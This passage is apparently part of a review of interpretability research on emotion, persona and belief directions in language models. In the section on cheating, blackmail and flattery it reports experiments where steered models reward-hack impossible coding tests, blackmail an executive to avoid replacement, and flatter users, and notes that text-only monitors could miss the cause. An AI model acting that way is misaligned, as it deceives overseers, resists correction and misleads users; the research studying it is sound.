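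Two directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular by default, so the low cosine proves little by itself. The more informative findings are that each set had nearly the same internal arrangement of emotions, and that steering with them had different effects. When the team steered Claude's reply to a plain greeting, present-speaker vectors made the reply express the emotion. Other-speaker vectors often made it respond to someone else's emotion, by apologising with the "angry" vector or reassuring with the "afraid" vector.

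The cosines between the two sets fit this behaviour. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. High arousal in the other speaker also tended to go with low arousal in the present one (correlation −0.47), while valence showed no such relation. But these links may partly reflect how Claude writes conversations, since it wrote the dialogues and may have written more convincing ones when the two assigned emotions went together naturally.

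### Emotion across the layers of Gemma

Hollowell measured how all 171 emotion vectors are arranged at each of the 46 layers of the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The similarity column compares each layer's table of cosines between emotions with the table at layer 31, the study's main layer. The other columns give the correlation of the first principal component with human ratings of valence, and of the second with human ratings of arousal.

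| Depth | Similarity to layer 31 | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Layers 22–26 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Layers 27–34 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Layers 35–40 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Layers 41–45 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Valence is partly present in the embeddings and hardly changes over the first 22 layers. The whole arrangement settles at layers 22 to 26 and then stays the same until near the end. Arousal starts at 0.18 and reaches 0.67 at layer 31.

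Some of the late jump in arousal comes from arousal moving between the second and third components. Before layer 27, its correlation with the second component changes sign several times. For example, it is 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. At layer 26, the best combination of the second and third components has a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, so much of the arousal information is already present.

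The vectors also became easier to read as words at about the same depth. When Hollowell applied the logit lens to each vector, the median rank of the emotion's own word improved from about 23,700 out of 256,000 tokens at layer 22 to about 5,400 at layer 23. This transition may not be typical. In the later comparison of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found it in both 27B versions, but in the 2B and 9B models the median emotion word was among the top 10,000 tokens from layer 0.

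The sweep and the Claude prompts test different things. The sweep shows how emotions relate to one another at each depth, averaged over whole stories, so it can't show when the model starts to represent a particular dose as dangerous. The embeddings can arrange "afraid" and "terrified" sensibly without any information about the dose.

### Where the vectors peak

Gemma's emotion vectors are often most active on tokens that do not express the emotion. Hollowell ran the 171 vectors over 47,274 documents and found the single most active token for each. For 90 of them (52.6%), it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, blank space or a function word such as "the". The number of vectors that peak on an irrelevant token could be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 peaks fell on relevant words.

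Numerals were the most common kind of peak token. Many were the digits in labels such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in a collection of conversations. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document. In the 148 cases where a top document contained the word for the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 9 times.

The vectors still respond to emotion. The passages that activated them most were usually emotional, and the vectors peaked on uninformative tokens less often than random directions, which did so 66% of the time. But the brightest token in a highlighted text isn't necessarily where the emotion is, so an average over the passage is a safer measure.

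The peaks may be accidents of the data, or they may be places where the model collects emotional information, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment at commas and names. Hollowell proposes testing this by ablating the emotion directions only at these tokens. If the model then did worse at a task that depends on the emotion, the peaks would be part of how the model works.

### Steering what the model prefers

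Sofroniew and colleagues used a list of 64 activities to test whether emotion vectors affect Claude's choices. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders, and compared the scores of the two possible answers. They used the results to give each activity an Elo rating, which is how chess players are ranked from wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

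Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that made the "hostile" vector more active tended to score lower (−0.74). The team then steered on the words describing half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after adding "blissful" and about 15% after adding "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference was a good predictor of its steering effect (0.85).

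The correlations were much the same at every depth, but steering strongly affected the model's choice only in a range of middle layers. The team suggests that attention heads in these layers may read the emotion from the description of each activity.

The pushes were very strong, at half the average length of the residual-stream vector, and may have changed how the model interpreted the descriptions. When the team asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people while steering towards "blissful", it described a delightful and heartwarming activity at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the rise in Elo may therefore come from the model misreading the activity rather than from a stronger preference for it.

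### Cheating, blackmail and flattery

The tests of harmful behaviour used much weaker pushes, of at most 0.1, so this objection has less force there. One set consisted of seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat (known as reward hacking), for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. The reward hacking rate was about 5% when the team steered against "desperate" and about 70% when they steered towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% when steering against it to about 10% when steering towards it.

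In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from emails that another system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released one rarely blackmails anyone and too often recognised the situation as a test. The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and one of the programming tasks, with pushes of 0.05.

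| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The programming task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. All the test lists rose in equal steps, so a formula could give the answer without adding up the numbers. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered towards "desperate", the model wrote code that checked ten numbers, assumed that the rest followed the pattern, and applied the formula. Its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone who monitored only the text could miss the emotional content that had made cheating more likely. Steering against "calm" produced the same kind of cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

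Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the rate did not simply rise with unpleasant emotions. Steering against "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. A moderate push towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but a strong one reduced the measured rate because the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat, which was no less harmful.

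The team found that steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude's replies more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. The "calm" vector had this effect even though it reduced blackmail and cheating. Steering against these emotions made replies less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift.

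These results are good evidence that later layers respond to the emotion vectors. The drop to 0% when the team steered against "desperate" also suggests that the ordinary behaviour relied partly on that direction, although subtracting a fixed amount is not the same as ablation. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the results, because different vectors had different, often opposite, effects.

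It is less clear which part of the "desperate" vector changes the model's behaviour. The vector comes from stories about desperate characters, who tend to do drastic things, so steering with it might add a tendency towards drastic action as well as the concept of desperation. Vectors from stories in which desperate people behave cautiously would help to separate the two.

### The search for a lasting state

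Claude's emotion vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current or coming words. Sofroniew and colleagues give the example that when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. A person's emotion, by contrast, usually outlasts the moment that caused it, so someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

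The vectors came from text that expresses emotions, so they might have missed a lasting emotional state that the text doesn't express. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built dialogues and stories in which an introduction states how a character feels, and the character's own words may or may not show it. They trained a single probe on all these dialogues and stories to identify which of 15 emotions the introduction named. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

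| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

These figures are weak evidence of a lasting state, because the probe failed on ordinary documents. Its readings there were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The team concludes that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the training texts. The neutral-topic result fits this explanation. Accuracy was by far the lowest in that condition, where a new introduction was added to existing conversations, so the wording of the conversations could not reveal the emotion. The probe could reach even 39% without a lasting state, because attention can carry information from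 the introduction to later tokens.

Another attempt used only the dialogues in which a character hides an emotion. The resulting vectors seemed to represent the act of hiding the emotion. The one for anger was active when people said they weren't angry in situations where they might well have been. Steering was also tested on a scene in which a friend offers help to a man who has just lost his grandmother. When the model was steered with the vector for hidden sadness, the man said he was fine and needed to be alone. When it was steered against the ordinary "sad" vector, he said he was excited. Steering with the vector for hidden anger had little or no effect on blackmail, although it should have had one if the vector represented anger inside the model.

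Sofroniew and colleagues infer that if the model tracks a character's lasting emotion, it probably does so in a nonlinear form or in the keys and values that attention uses. Each token's key is a vector that determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the content that attention then copies to them. The model could leave the emotion at the token where it first appeared and retrieve it when needed, as it seems to do when a text mentions a person again. A mood that looks steady over a conversation might then be the same emotion retrieved many times.

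### Why this doesn't settle whether anything is felt

The team uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on the model's representations of emotion concepts. They say the term does not imply any experience. The model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters, so an active "terrified" vector doesn't show that anyone is terrified. It is active in the Tylenol prompt, for example, although the only person described there is in an excellent mood.

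The causal results don't settle whether the model feels anything either. To write convincing characters, a model needs something that makes a desperate character act desperately, whether or not the model feels anything. The failure to find a lasting state also doesn't show that feeling is absent. A brain maintains its states through continuing activity, while a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so the two might support similar behaviour in different ways. Some theories hold that emotions depend on the body, which would mean a language model can't have them, but measurements of the residual stream can't show whether those theories are right.

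A model's answers about how it feels can't serve as independent evidence of what its emotion vectors mean, because the answers depend on those same vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with an emotion vector and asked how it felt, its answers shifted towards that emotion.

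## Personality traits and the model's default character

Claude's emotion vectors follow the emotion that suits the current words, but a personality trait should last longer: a patient person is patient on most days and with most people. This idea is harder to apply to language models because they can write as almost any character, although post-training gives them a default one, the helpful assistant. Researchers have looked in activation space for directions that correspond to single traits, and for the position of the default assistant among the other characters a model can play.

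### How to build a trait direction

Many of these studies use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and "evil". A persona vector is a difference-of-means vector made from text that the model writes itself. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. One prompt asks the model to show the trait, another asks for the opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, for example, an "evil" character advises keeping the cash. A second model, the judge, scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass. Then

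```
v = mean(h over answers with the trait) − mean(h over answers with its opposite)
```

where each answer contributes the average activation over its tokens. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits with such vectors, including 17 that matter for clinicians.

The average leaves out the prompt's tokens, but attention carries information from the prompt into the answer, so the vector may partly represent the instruction to play a part. Like any difference of means, it may also reflect other differences between the answers, such as how blunt they are.

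### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each role. They paired these with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role. The default assistant also gave 1,200 answers to the same questions, with neutral system prompts or none.

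A judge sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those that showed some of its attributes while still identifying as an AI, and those that did neither. For each role, the team averaged the middle-layer activations over all answer tokens separately for the first two groups, so one role could yield two vectors. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. The team then subtracted the mean role vector and ran principal component analysis.

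Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance between roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Its cosines with the role vectors correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The later components matched less well, and Lu and colleagues label the third only tentatively.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
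| First | bard, trickster to analyst, examiner | wanderer, trickster to evaluator, reviewer | ghost, bard to tutor, consultant |
| Second | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |
| Third | solitary to relational | empathetic to blunt | passionate to robotic |

The team then projected the default assistant's average activation onto the components, scaling each one so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. The main difference between characters in these models is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

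The study's design probably contributes to this result. Each of the 275 roles can yield at most one fully played vector, so at least 102 of the 377 vectors in the smallest set came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. Mixing these with answers given in character builds in a contrast between the assistant and the other characters. However, the analysis did not include the default assistant's own vector, and the fully played roles also spread out along the first component. Replacing the roles with 240 traits gave a similar component, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

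### Moving along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means, because the first component might not have the same meaning in other models:

```
axis = mean(h as default assistant) − mean(fully played role vectors)
```

At the middle layer, the assistant direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. To test its effect, the researchers steered the models along it while asking questions about identity under 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher and debugger. Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still identified as an AI. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

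Qwen tended to invent human biographies, Gemma usually adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. The axis runs from one specific character to the average of all the others, so its far end is not a single character. The character a model adopts when steered away from that specific one may depend on which other characters are most likely in that model.

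When a model plays a role, its default assistant character may remain partly active. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoder features in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it played one of four roles (including a janitor and a dog), and when it wrote stories. The comparison used features at the tokens between turns and at the pronouns "you" and "I". At layers 9, 17 and 22, role-play shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the default assistant, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. Steering with one of the assistant's features made role-played characters keep asking whether they could help. Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because many role-play prompts differed from the assistant prompts only in the system prompt, whereas the story prompts set a different kind of task. Removing features that depended on the exact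 wording of the instructions, as the study did, doesn't remove this difference in task.

### Drift during conversations

A model can move along the axis without being asked to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three target models stayed close to the default in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Practical questions and requests to edit text kept them near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away.

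The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a slow slide. An embedding of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. Like the emotion vectors, the axis seems to reflect what the current reply calls for. The conversations became more intense, partly because of the model's earlier replies, so the position could fall steadily even without a lasting internal state.

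To test whether the change in position affects what the model says, Lu and colleagues limited it by a method they call activation capping. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed, then

```
h ← h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v
```

With v = (0, 1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (1, 0.5, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1), while (1, 3, 1) does not change. Unlike ordinary steering, capping therefore changes only activations whose component along v is below τ. The team capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ near the average for the default assistant. This reduced harmful answers to requests framed as role-play by nearly 60%, with little effect on four tests of ability.

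In one simulated conversation, a user came to believe they were awakening the model. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user they were "touching the edges of something real", even as the user's relatives worried. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen stayed cautious. This is good evidence that the position along the axis affects such replies, though individual conversations only illustrate the effect, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones.

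Coding may not always keep a model in its default character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models on long sessions in which an AI agent writes code, and found substantial drift in some of them. It measured drift using the models' answers, not their activations, and found it mainly in their style and in how they answered questions about identity. Claude generated the sessions, so the other models may partly have been copying Claude's way of writing.

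### Where the default character comes from

Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained model's answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, repeated the rest of the analysis, and found almost the same components. This suggests that the model learns the main differences between characters from ordinary text, and that post-training selects a position among them. But because both versions processed the same answers, some of the similarity must come from the text itself, as with Hollowell's emotion stories. The result also doesn't show that the base model would write such characters unaided.

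A steering test gives more direct evidence. The team added the post-trained models' Assistant Axis to base versions of Gemma and Llama as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant made the models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. They also used words such as "friendly" and "helpful" more often when listing their own traits. The direction therefore had related effects before post-training, although it led the base models to describe helpful people rather than an AI.

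Trait directions appear very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 stages of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They could have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model writes coherently. "Evil" reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

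The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the fully post-trained model. The direction changed considerably during training but kept a part that later layers respond to. The content of the traits also changed. The "evil" answers became more sadistic as pretraining went on, so the same label may not describe exactly the same trait throughout. Post-training made the base-model vectors less effective at bringing out "evil" and sycophancy, mostly during the stage when the model learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

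### The Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions). Researchers derived these traits from statistical analysis of how people describe themselves and one another, so they allow a comparison with people that a list of invented roles doesn't.

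In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The answers gave each character a score on every trait and a short self-description. Frising and Balcells then had the model answer everyday questions in keeping with each description, and fitted linear regressions that predicted the scores from the activations. The resulting directions also separated adjectives typical of each trait from their opposites, most accurately in the middle to late layers. Because the scores came from Llama's own answers, the results show that its activations match those answers, but not that they match how people would rate the characters.

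Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured the model's own traits instead. For each trait they averaged the activations for answers that show it, answers that avoid it and neutral answers. With v as the persona vector and s as the judge's score for the answers, they computed

```
c = (h_neutral − h_avoid) · v / |v|²
score = s_avoid + c (s_show − s_avoid)
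```

If the two extremes score 10 and 90 and the neutral answers lie 60% of the way from the low one to the high one, the model's score is 58. These scores changed much less than questionnaire results when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the role-play instructions. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores predict how the model behaves.

Studies disagree about how much steering along these directions can change a model's output. Frising and Balcells changed which statements Llama chose to describe itself, but had little effect on its open-ended text. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found that difference-of-means vectors beat a strong prompting method on open-ended questions in 11 of 14 models. The effect was usually strongest near the middle layers. It grew steadily with steering strength, and in 89%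 of cases a straight line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the steered trait's score.

Technique probably explains part of the difference. Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the answer. Blas and colleagues found that steering fewer tokens weakened the effect, and they also searched for the strongest steering that kept the text fluent. Their test answers began with "I would" and were at most 64 tokens long, so the test measured what the model said it would do.

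### How the traits go together

The Big Five traits are correlated in people. In the widely used Big Two model, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to occur together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues tested four of these links by steering one trait and measuring the other. The cosines in the table come from a separate study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025).

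| Pair of traits | Link in people | Cosine between directions | Models that showed the link (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | positive | 0.33 | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | negative | −0.55 | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | positive | 0.68 | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | negative | −0.41 | 1 |

No model showed all four links, but the test was strict, because steering either trait in either direction had to move the other the right way. The results therefore indicate a partial match with people. All four cosines have the expected sign, but they would also have it without anything like human trait structure if the directions for the four desirable traits shared a component for being good and neuroticism had the opposite one. Evaluation, meaning how good or bad something is, was also the largest factor in Osgood's word ratings.

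Frising and Balcells, however, found that their five directions were nearly perpendicular. The choice of method alone can produce such a difference. Suppose two traits have perpendicular directions in the model, but their scores correlate at 0.3 among the characters in the data. A difference of means for each trait includes some of the other trait's direction, which gives (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1), with a cosine of 0.55. A regression can separate the traits and give (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. In Frising and Balcells' study, the directions of greatest variance for different traits tended to align, while the regression directions did not.

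Steering can still work when the directions for different traits overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards "nervous" also made it more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, forcing all the directions to be perpendicular substantially weakened their effects. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts one direction for a combination of traits, without assuming that the directions for the individual traits add up to it.

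The closest match with people comes from ratings of fictional characters. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 77 million ratings by volunteers on 385 scales, such as cowardly to brave. For each pair of scales, they computed how strongly the ratings correlated across characters. They then built a direction for every scale in Qwen 2.5 7B and correlated the directions in the same way. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.77, or 0.71 without pairs of near-synonyms. The first two components of the model's directions explained 59% of their variance and corresponded to intellectual competence and social warmth, the two dimensions that a 1968 study found in human impressions.

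Some of this agreement came from the prompts. To elicit bravery, Geng and colleagues told the model to be one of the characters people had rated bravest. Scales with similar human ratings therefore often shared characters, which would make their directions more alike. When the prompts named no characters, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 scales that allowed the comparison. That is still high, so most of the agreement doesn't come from the names.

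The results of Geng and colleagues are compatible with those of Blas and colleagues, because the ratings measure which traits people expect to find together in a character, while the Big Two model describes which traits actually occur together in people. A language model that learns from stories and descriptions could reproduce those expectations well without its own answers varying as people's personalities do.

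### One assistant in 31 languages

Nearly all this work is in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The team estimated the amount of training text in each language from its share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive. Languages with a larger share tended to have axes closer to the English one (correlation 0.77). The average cosine was 0.85 for languages with plentiful text and 0.58 for those with the least.

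Noise explains little of this. Two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili ones 0.886. If random errors account for these gaps, the usual correction is

```
0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41
```

so the true cosine between English and Swahili is still low. Translation is a more serious concern. An AI model translated all the roles and questions, nobody checked the results, and a translated role can have different associations. Qwen also played roles fully in only 38% of answers in the languages with the least text, compared with 82% in those with the most. The team used only fully played answers for the axis, but these may have come from a narrower set of roles or questions.

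Chinese doesn't fit the trend. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, although Chinese text is plentiful and Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Yoo and colleagues suggest that post-training may have given the Chinese assistant an additional element, such as stricter rule-following, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

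Because of these differences, activation capping with a threshold calibrated in English would alter the ordinary default state in all 30 other languages. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis increased harmful answers by an average of 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. This small gap suggests that the axes share much of what affects behaviour, even where their overall directions differ considerably.

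### Style or disposition

Claude helped choose the roles and questions for the persona map, so the map may leave out kinds of character that Claude would not suggest. The number of components also depends on the list of roles, just as three factors explained more of Osgood's ratings when many scales were similar. Agreement between three models doesn't remove this problem, because all three played the same roles. Geng and colleagues' scales and ratings came from people, so their map depends less on one model's choices, although another AI model wrote their scenarios.

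Persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations when Lu and colleagues applied them to 18,777 answers from a collection of chats. The rest probably concerns the subject and grammar of the answers. The components can still matter despite their low share, since a small change in the right direction can have large effects. The percentages also include more than personality. A poet and an analyst differ in vocabulary and sentence structure, and any such difference in ordinary chats counts towards the variance explained.

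The most serious objection is that a trait direction may capture how a character talks rather than what it tends to do. Geng and colleagues found signs of this when they projected the quoted lines of 256 new characters onto their trait directions. The resulting profiles agreed only moderately with human ratings, with a median correlation of 0.33 over all the scales. Where the correlation was negative, the character's speech was misleading. For example, Little John is Robin Hood's loyal companion, but his blunt lines made him look cold.

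Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared how steering affects self-report and behavior in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model with the same vector while it answered personality questionnaires and while it played two gambling games. In one game, each pump of a balloon increases both the reward and the risk of a burst. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random directions.

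| Source of the directions | Changed self-report | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |
| The model's own choices in the game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |

Stronger steering didn't make the trait descriptions affect behaviour. The instructions seemed to change both self-report and behaviour, but they kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed directions for surface cues, such as choosing larger quantities. The directions that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour. The researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks by combining one direction of each kind with opposite signs.

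These results concern one trait, two games and fairly small models. They show that a change in how a model describes itself is poor evidence of a change in what it does, but not that every trait direction is only about style. Claude's emotion vectors did change its behaviour in tests of cheating and blackmail. The directions from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the team applied them to the other game, so they hadn't captured a general willingness to take risks either. People's risk-taking also varies from one activity to another, though a general tendency explains part of it.

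## Beliefs of story characters and attributes of users

In a false-belief task, a character in a story does not see something change. For example, Tom leaves his keys in the bowl by the door and goes for a run, and while he is out, Mia moves them to the desk drawer. The correct answer to where Tom will look first is "the bowl", because he does not know that Mia moved the keys. Psychologists have used such tasks since the 1980s to test whether children have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people.

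Correct answers alone don't show how a language model solves the task, because its training text contains many stories like this one. Small changes to the stories can also make a model fail. Researchers have therefore looked at whether the model's activations encode what a character believes separately from what is true in the story.

### Reading what a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral 7B short stories followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false, but Noor believes it. In another version, she sees the swap and knows the statement is false. Using both versions, the team could train one linear probe for whether the statement was true and another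 for whether the character believed it.

Each probe reads the output of a single attention head at the last token, before it enters the residual stream. In Mistral, this output is 128 numbers, which a matrix turns into the 4,096 numbers that the head adds to the stream. The information may be harder to isolate once it is combined with everything else in the stream, so these accuracies don't show how well a probe on the stream would do.

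Many heads outside the first layers encoded whether the statement was true. Reading the character's belief from most heads worked no better than chance, but accuracy exceeded 80% for a group in the middle layers. To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the best heads towards the combination "the character believes this, and it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, and the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek 7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions correct rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek favour the outdated answer whether or not the character had seen the change.

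*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extended the method in 2025 to models that also process video. A 2024 follow-up by Bortoletto and colleagues found that the belief representations changed with irrelevant wording in the prompt. As with truth probes, a high score on one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to scores on others.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

An outdated photograph, like an outdated belief, represents something as it used to be, but understanding the photograph doesn't require reasoning about a mind. Neuroscientists compare the two because the right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many take this as evidence that part of the brain is dedicated to reasoning about minds, though some dispute it.

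*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) makes the same comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeats part of it in Gemma 2 27B. It adds a third task, in Python, that involves no mind or story.

| Task | Outdated version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice go to find the food truck? | Alice leaves before Bob moves the truck | Alice sees Bob move it |
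| Photograph: where does it show the truck? | The photographer takes it before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Python: what is b[1]? | `b = a.copy()`, then a[1] changes | `b = a`, then a[1] changes |

In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name.

The team replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from a different prompt, and measured how the scores of the two possible answers changed. By using prompts with the same answer but different reasons for it, they could test whether a head carries the answer or the reason. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses the move, while in another it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she sees it. In both stories, Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue, so that is the correct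 answer. If a head carries only the information that the belief is outdated, then moving its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards "Juniper Lane", the truck's old location in the second story.

Heads with this effect were concentrated in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48. To find the heads that carry the answer, the team used pairs of stories that had different answers but matched on whether the belief was outdated. Those heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the stories differed in both the answer and whether the belief was outdated, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation 0.98 across all 1,920 heads). Gemma showed the same order of layers and the same additive pattern.

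Most of the heads that responded to outdated beliefs also responded to outdated photographs and copied lists. Across all heads, the effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph task and at 0.87 with those in the Python list task. The team also steered 22 of the belief heads, using the average difference between outdated and updated prompts in each task. The table shows each direction's effect on the answer scores as a share of the effect of the task's own direction.

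| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than directions from beliefs did. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. But the tasks overlap only partly, especially Python and photographs, so each task may also use something of its own.

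The stories always mention the outdated location first, so the heads might have produced these results by detecting "first location" rather than "outdated". In Python programs that varied the two separately, the similarity between the heads' outputs followed whether the list was a copy (0.85) much more closely than any measure of the queried item's position (at most 0.21). Moving the heads' outputs between prompts still worked when the answer was at the same position in both.

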